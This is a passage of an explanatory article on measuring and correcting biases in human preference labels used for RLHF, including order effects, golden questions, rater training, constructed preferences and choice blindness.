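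In the second survey, a representative sample of 1,202 people answered 22 questions on social and political issues, and Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani compared groups such as men and women. On nine questions, the response-time method and an ordinary test of proportions gave different results. For example, 36% of women and 25% of men supported gender quotas. This difference was significant in the test of proportions, but the response-time method did not confirm it. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani suspect that some people gave the socially acceptable answer.

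Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani calculate the smallest share of answers that would have to change for the ordinary test to agree with theirs. For gender quotas it is 4.3%, which they treat as a lower bound on the response bias. That interpretation is only right if the two groups don't really differ, and the researchers acknowledge that their condition can fail even when the groups do differ. The result can also depend on how many of the fastest answers the analyst discards. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani dropped the fastest 5%, but dropping 5.2% would have turned a non-significant difference into a significant one on a question about limiting international trade.

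### Asking the same question again

Showing people exactly the same pair twice measures the noise in their choices, even when the rewards are unknown. In the three-day retest from the first section, participants made the same choice 68% of the time. If all the pairs were equally hard and nobody remembered their first choice, each person chose their favoured answer 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. That means β times the reward difference is about 1.4, but the retest can't determine β and the reward difference separately.

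Repeating a pair with the answers swapped adds the effect of order. In the earlier example, A wins 60% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, so exact repeats would agree 51.3% of the time and swapped repeats 49.0%. The gap of 2.3 percentage points is the square of the 15-point order effect (0.15² = 0.0225).

To estimate the average order effect, we should count how often raters choose the first answer. Repeating comparisons with the answers swapped measures the squared effect, which is hard to detect when the effect is small. These repeats are mainly useful when some raters favor the first answer and others favor the second, because opposite effects cancel in an average but their squares don't.

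Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, copied each stored label with the two options reversed to stop their reward model from learning order effects. The copy contains the same choice, including any effect of the original order, so it can't replace asking the question again with the options reversed.

Asking the same question twice also doesn't reveal any bias that affects both answers in the same way. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani point out that people can be expected to repeat socially acceptable answers, so the usual statistical corrections for measurement error don't remove the bias toward those answers.

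### Questions with known answers

If we know which answer is better, we know which choices are mistakes. Suppose a collector plants a factual error in one answer of each pair. Raters choose the correct answer 88% of the time when it is the longer one (log-odds of about 2.0) and 62% when it is the shorter one (about 0.5). If the errors are equally serious in both sets of pairs, the same calculation as for display order gives a quality gap of 1.25 and a length bonus of 0.75. We could not identify this bonus from ordinary labels, as the second section explained.

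Companies already use such "golden questions" to check whether raters are paying attention. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that good ones have a clear answer and look like the other questions in the task. They suggest using a few tens, or up to a hundred. Raters who know that a bonus depends on passing have a reason to do just enough to pass, so adding questions improves the test's reliability only slowly. According to the paper's theory, going from 25 questions to 100 reduces the variance of the pass-or-fail result by a factor of about 2.4. If raters didn't adjust their effort, the variance would fall exponentially with the number of questions.

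An experiment with 90 paid annotators compared two kinds of checks, golden questions and explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option". For both kinds, annotators who got every check right were more accurate on the other questions than those who missed at least one. The gap was larger for golden questions, so they were better at identifying careful raters.

Careful raters can still be biased. Liu and colleagues choose as golden questions the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, optionally with experts filtering them. If the reward model has learned to overrate long answers, some answers will be marked correct only because they are long, and raters who share the bias will pass. To measure a bias that raters share with the reward model, we need pairs whose correct choice we know from another source, such as the planted errors above.

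Bias is also hard to detect with very easy questions. A length bonus of 0.75 for the worse answer lowers accuracy from 95% to 90% when the quality gap is 3, but from 62% to 44% when the gap is 0.5. The collector should therefore choose questions where they are certain which answer is better but raters won't find it obvious.

The measured bonus may not apply to questions without known answers. For example, raters who overrate long answers about history may not overrate long poems or long personal advice. A collector can compare the bonus across several subjects that have known answers. If it is about the same in all of them, using it for other subjects is more reasonable, but still requires assuming that it is similar there.

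### Training raters to fit the model

Instead of finding out how raters judge, a collector can tell them how to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a delivery game like the one in the section on short-sightedness. They taught people its rewards and then steered them towards one of that section's two rules for comparing clips, summed rewards or regret. The table shows how many choices each rule predicted correctly:

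| Change to the task | Intended rule | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's total rewards or regret | Summed rewards | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train raters to follow the rule | Summed rewards | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train them in one game, then test them in another | Summed rewards | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
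| Reword the question | Summed rewards | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the totals requires the collector to know the rewards before people make their comparisons, but the other changes don't. In the last two rows, the usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were which path "has better immediate outcomes" and which "reflects better decision-making". The groups were small, with about 40 people each in the first experiment and nine or ten in the others.

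This kind of training makes a modelling assumption true instead of testing it. If raters add up only the rewards they see, they haven't already counted the later consequences, which solves the double-counting problem from the section on short-sightedness. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the training to be most useful for chatbots that carry out long tasks, because the rules are largely the same for single answers.

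Raters who follow a rule may not agree with it. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained to add up rewards rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, while people trained on regret rated their agreement with theirs at 6.3. The first group's labels show how well they applied the rule, but may not match what they would have preferred.

Better agreement with the rule didn't always improve the learned rewards either. In the same game, rewards learned from raters trained on summed rewards led to near-optimal play less often than those learned from untrained raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of clips that ended early. When they added 50 artificial comparisons with such clips, the results improved.

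They also suggest collecting one dataset for each rule. People can judge an outcome differently from the decision that led to it. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket is usually a bad decision. A collector who randomly assigned a question about outcomes or a question about decisions could measure how far raters' answers differ, which isn't possible with only one question.

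### A design for 10,000 comparisons

Suppose a collector can pay 100 raters for 100 judgements each, and is worried about order, noise and a bonus for length. The software should randomise the order every time and record the positions, the rater and the response time, which costs almost nothing. The judgements could be divided like this:

| Judgements | What raters compare | What it measures | Smallest effect it would detect |
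|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | New pairs, once each | Rewards and, together with the known-answer pairs, the average order effect | Raters choose the first answer 51.5% of the time |
| 1,000 | Pairs they judged several days earlier, in a new random order | Noise and uneven order effects | Swapping lowers agreement by 8 percentage points |
| 1,000 | Pairs with a known answer, half with the better answer longer | Length bonus | A bonus of 0.22 |

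"Detect" here means an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, which requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors.

For the order effect, the collector counts how often raters chose the first answer in the 9,000 judgements that aren't repeats. The standard error is 0.53 percentage points, so the smallest detectable lean is 1.5 points. For evenly matched answers, that lean corresponds to a push (η) of 0.06, a fifth of the 0.30 in the earlier example. If raters' personal habits vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the smallest detectable lean rises to 2.0 points. Having more raters each make fewer comparisons would lower it again.

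About half of the 1,000 repeats will have the answers swapped. The 500 in the original order measure agreement to within about 4 points. Comparing them with the swapped repeats is a weak test, because agreement falls by 8 points only if the typical win rate changes by 29 points when the order changes. Rater IDs are much better for finding personal habits. With 90 first-time judgements per rater, they would reveal differences in how often raters choose the first answer if those differences have a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points.

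The figure for the length bonus assumes that raters get about 80% of the known-answer pairs right. If the pairs are easier and raters get 95% right, the smallest detectable bonus is 0.41. Ten known answers per rater are too few to assess individual raters, so a collector who also wants to pay raters extra for accuracy would need several times as many.

The estimated rewards are roughly 12% less precise when 2,000 of the 10,000 judgements don't cover new pairs than when all of them do. If that loss is too large, the collector should cut the repeats first, because the random order and rater IDs already reveal most order effects, while only the rest of the 2,000 can measure the length bonus.

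## Is there a stable preference for a correction to recover?

Subtracting a bias from a rater's choices makes sense only if the rater has a stable preference that the bias distorts. The corrections in earlier sections assume this. But many psychologists think that people often have no settled preference until someone asks for one, and then work it out from whatever the question brings to mind. If so, removing the effect of one wording may just leave the effect of another.

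### Found or made?

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews the experiments behind this view. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of them on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers chose between two bets:

- Bet 1: an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- Bet 2: a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

People chose the two bets about equally often, then named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of those who had chosen Bet 1, 87% asked more for Bet 2, reversing their earlier preference. Economists who set out to discredit such reversals mostly reproduced them. The reversals disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

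Choices and prices can't both reveal one fixed ranking, and we can't assume that the choices are the accurate ones. In another experiment, people compared two road-safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme. According to Slovic, when people choose, they favour the option that is best on the most important attribute, because that choice is easy to justify. If raters think accuracy matters most, pairwise labels may therefore give it more weight than scores for single answers would.

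The economist Charles Plott defended the older view with his discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have coherent preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, explore the related idea that anomalies are errors in what people state, which would leave the standard theory intact. However, Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, reports that when he and his colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis, violations of standard theory often survived repeated experience with real incentives. *The Synthesis of Preference* takes a middle position, arguing that research on constructed preferences may have gone too far because people also have lasting dispositions.

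### What each view predicts

Suppose the log-odds of favouring A are 1.5 when the instructions ask which answer to keep, and −0.5 when they ask which to discard. If raters have a stable preference, the quality gap could be 0.5, with the first instruction adding 1 and the second subtracting 1. But the labels would be the same if raters constructed their preferences, favouring A when looking for strengths and B when looking for faults. In that case, 0.5 would just be an average of two different judgements.

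Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add a third possibility from survey research: a non-attitude, which is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related.

| What we do | Stable preference | Constructed preference | Non-attitude |
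|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question exactly | Answers mostly agree, unless the options are close | Answers mostly agree while the context stays the same | Answers agree about as often as chance |
| Reword it | Answers shift around a fixed preference | Answers shift, and no wording is neutral | Answers change at random |
| Give practice and feedback | Answers converge | Answers may settle in different places | Answers may become real opinions |
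| Show people their conflicting answers | They usually know which one is right | They may not be able to choose | They have no reason to choose either |

Exact repeats can therefore reveal non-attitudes, but they don't distinguish a stable preference from one that people construct the same way each time. The timing of repeats also matters. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases within each session and across up to five sessions. Someone who gives different answers to the same case within a session is probably answering noisily, while someone who is consistent within each session but changes between sessions may have changed their mind.

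### Ratings that change with the wording

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests were. Both datasets use scales of about 100 points, so neither contains pairwise labels.

PRISM contains 136 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to near-identical requests. The answers were also identical in only 65 of these. In the others, people may have had good reason to score the answers differently. In 44 cases the request, the answer and the chatbot were the same. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

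The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled preference. They relied heavily on the content. For example, they counted a large swing in ratings of a greeting as a non-attitude because nobody seems likely to have strong views about greetings. That is plausible but still an interpretation. The 44 cases also include only ratings that differed, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are.

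The PluriHarms test used seven pairs of similar requests. In three pairs, the requests asked for the same thing in different words, and in the other four, one request was more harmful. Of 673 checks, 78 (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent. In 47 of these, ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points, and in 31, the less harmful request was rated more than 15 points higher. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and the reworded version 0.

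We don't know how much of this is due to wording, because nobody in PluriHarms rated exactly the same request twice. For two versions of a question about security research, 22% of people were strongly inconsistent, yet the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3. The changes went both ways and nearly cancelled, as they would with noise. For the reactor requests, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, which is harder to explain by noise alone. The gap could be a framing effect, or people may have seen a real difference between the two requests, even though the one researcher who compared them considered them equivalent.

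### What happened without the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure to find the least consistent raters. They grouped requests by type of harm and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a group with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. People with below-median variation rated requests 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than people with above-median variation. This is the gap between the two halves, although the paper describes it as the shift from filtering. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by about 6.6 points.

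The paper also reports that filtering changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The researchers repeatedly drew samples of five raters and compared their verdicts with those from all raters. In an appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent raters were included, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones were. Removing half the raters at random would also change some close verdicts, so we would need that comparison to know how much inconsistency matters.

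The measure may also class careful people as inconsistent. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every request that mentions self-harm, while another gives 20 to a question about prevention and 95 to a request for instructions. The second rater's scores vary more and look less consistent, but that rater has paid more attention to what each person is asking for. This could partly explain why the "inconsistent" raters were more lenient.

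### A missing preference or only noise?

Ghafouri and colleagues object to a defence of the standard model that treats all of this as noise a better noise model could account for. They accept that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat that as a weak preference. But a noise model treats non-attitudes the same way as weak preferences, even though a non-attitude contains no information about what the person values. They also report that inconsistencies remained among raters who passed attention checks, so carelessness doesn't fully explain them.

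For pairwise labels, this distinction often matters little. A rater with no opinion and no habits picks each answer half the time, as does a rater who thinks the answers are equally good, so a Bradley–Terry model correctly learns a gap of zero from both. But if raters without an opinion fall back on a shared habit, such as choosing the longer answer, the model learns that habit as if it were a preference. As with anchoring, comparisons also cancel any shift that affects both answers' scores equally.

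### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After each of 10 comparisons, a new page showed an answer, presented as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better. In four of those 10 cases, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected.

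People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions. The written explanations show what people were relying on:

| Explanation after a swap | Share |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9.0% |
| Described the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
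| Described the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

The second row is evidence against the most sceptical reading. In a third of cases, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, even though the page showed something else. Nine people who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some probably noticed and said nothing. Forgetting which of two unfamiliar texts you picked doesn't mean you picked it for no reason. Wu would have had to show people the same pairs again to find out whether their preferences were stable. An earlier study of faces found that swapped choices influenced what people chose later, which fits the constructed view better.

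Some datasets, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, ask raters to justify each label. The experiment casts doubt on using these written reasons to find biases, because in a fifth of the swaps, people gave specific reasons for a choice they had not made.

The 91% is not an error rate for preference data, because no real labelling platform swaps choices like this. In a separate experiment, Wu reversed random labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and trained reward models on them. A small model's average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were wrong, and a larger model's halved at 33%. Yet with 30% of labels reversed, the small model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 4.5 percentage points.

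The Bradley–Terry formula shows why. If raters choose A over B 88% of the time, the reward gap is 2. Reversing a random fifth of the labels lowers A's share to 73% and the gap to 1, but A is still ahead, so a developer who checks only accuracy would barely notice. Because these reversals are random, the example doesn't show what happens when the labels all depend on the same context.

### Several values in one rater

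A person can have stable values and still have no stable answer. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model someone with several priorities, such as honesty and kindness, that can pull in opposite directions. Instead of subtracting at once, the model keeps two totals:

evidence for A = sum of (importance × strength) over the priorities that favour A

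evidence for B = sum of (importance × strength) over the priorities that favour B

If both totals are small, the person is indifferent. If both are large and similar, the person is conflicted. Here are three examples with the sensitivity (β) of 10 and the thresholds of 0.25 that Flanigan and Si use in one of their simulations:

| Pair | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | State | Bradley–Terry share for A |
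|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answers hardly differ | 0.12 | 0.02 | Indifferent | 73% |
| A is more honest, B is kinder | 0.50 | 0.40 | Conflicted | 73% |
| A is more honest and about as kind | 0.40 | 0.10 | Prefers A | 95% |

The first two rows are identical in forced-choice data because only the difference affects the label. An indifferent user would accept either answer, but a conflicted user might want a third answer that is both honest and kind.

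Some evidence suggests that people feel such conflicts. Flanigan and Si reanalysed interviews in which 20 people talked through three choices between kidney patients. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight showed signs in at least two choices. The signs included hedging and self-correction, which are also common in ordinary speech.

They then simulated people who had to choose even when undecided. Some tossed a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some chose the patient most like themselves. When a learner assumed Bradley–Terry errors, its estimates of the priorities' importance were off by 14–24% of the maximum possible error. As a result, a typical decision lost at most 2.6% of the value at stake, but the worst decisions lost 17–39%.

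Letting simulated people report indecision helped a lot. In one setting, the error in the priorities fell below 0.05 (out of a maximum of 2) after about 25 questions. With forced choices it was still 0.16 after 100, even though those simulated people made only Bradley–Terry errors. A single "can't decide" button worked about as well as separate buttons for conflict and indifference. But the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, and real raters might press the button to save effort.

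Some stable preferences can't appear in pairwise labels. Suppose a rater wants a chatbot's stories to have as many heroines as heroes. Whether the next story should have a heroine depends on all the others, so the rater has no fixed answer for a single pair. Flanigan and Si prove that the strongest priorities of this kind can't be detected from such comparisons.

### Is a liking for long answers a bias?

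Even when raters have a stable preference, someone must decide whether it is one to correct. Raters often choose longer answers, and there are at least three possible reasons:

- Taste: they enjoy a fuller explanation.
- Useful signal: longer answers usually contain more information, so length is a reasonable guide when checking every detail would take too long.
- Error: they mistake padding for substance.

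Experiments can narrow down why raters prefer longer answers. A data collector can pad an answer with words that add no information. If raters still prefer the padded version, extra information can't be the reason in that pair. The collector can then give raters a list of the facts in each answer. If the preference disappears, raters were probably using length to judge content. If it remains, it may be a taste for longer answers or a mistake that the list didn't correct.

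Reward models can also score longer answers higher for reasons unrelated to raters. When Wu reversed half the labels, which left no information in them, the reward model still tended to do this, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score. A developer would therefore need to check the labels before attributing a reward model's length bias to the raters.

### Considered judgement and paternalism

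One way to settle such cases is to ask what people would choose after careful thought. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that people normally correct inconsistent preferences once they notice them. Sugden points out that they gave no evidence for this.

In emails to Sugden in 2015, Kahneman defended a weaker claim, that people often know which of their conflicting answers better represents them. In his example, a person arrives at a theatre having lost either their ticket or its value in cash, and must decide whether to buy a ticket. People who considered the lost ticket first often said they would not buy another, then changed their minds after considering the lost cash. People who considered the lost cash first said they would buy a ticket and stuck to that, so both groups tended to end up with the same answer. But when people saw that they had answered the same question differently when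 it was described in terms of lives saved and lives lost, they were "dumbfounded" and could not say which answer was right. Kahneman described both observations as informal.

Kahneman used this idea to defend libertarian paternalism, the policy of steering people towards what they would want on reflection while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Sugden objects that a planner who does this must assume people have stable views about which situations bring out their true preferences, and he doubts they usually do. Horter and colleagues, whose AI judge overrode most of the labels, raise a similar worry about their own method.

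The charge of paternalism applies a little differently to raters, because they usually judge answers for other people. Discounting the label of a rater who mistook padding for substance is ordinary quality control. But if the users also like long answers, the same correction overrides the preferences of the people it is meant to serve.

One compromise is to correct a label only where the rater would agree on reflection. Kahneman's theatre example suggests a way to test this. Raters could judge each pair twice, once from the full answers and once from lists of their contents, in random order, and then give a final verdict. If about 30% finally choose the padded answer whichever version they saw first, that is good evidence that most raters would accept the correction. If 65% choose it after seeing the full answers first but 30% after seeing the lists first, the verdict depends on the order.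 The collector could then leave the pair unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel do with conflicting choices.

Reflection can go wrong as well. A rater who has just read that people overrate long answers may agree just to please the researcher, and Wu's participants defended choices they had never made. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through using AI systems, so a system helps to create the feedback it learns from. People who have read long chatbot answers for years may sincerely approve of them on reflection, and under the test above, that approval would count as a considered preference.
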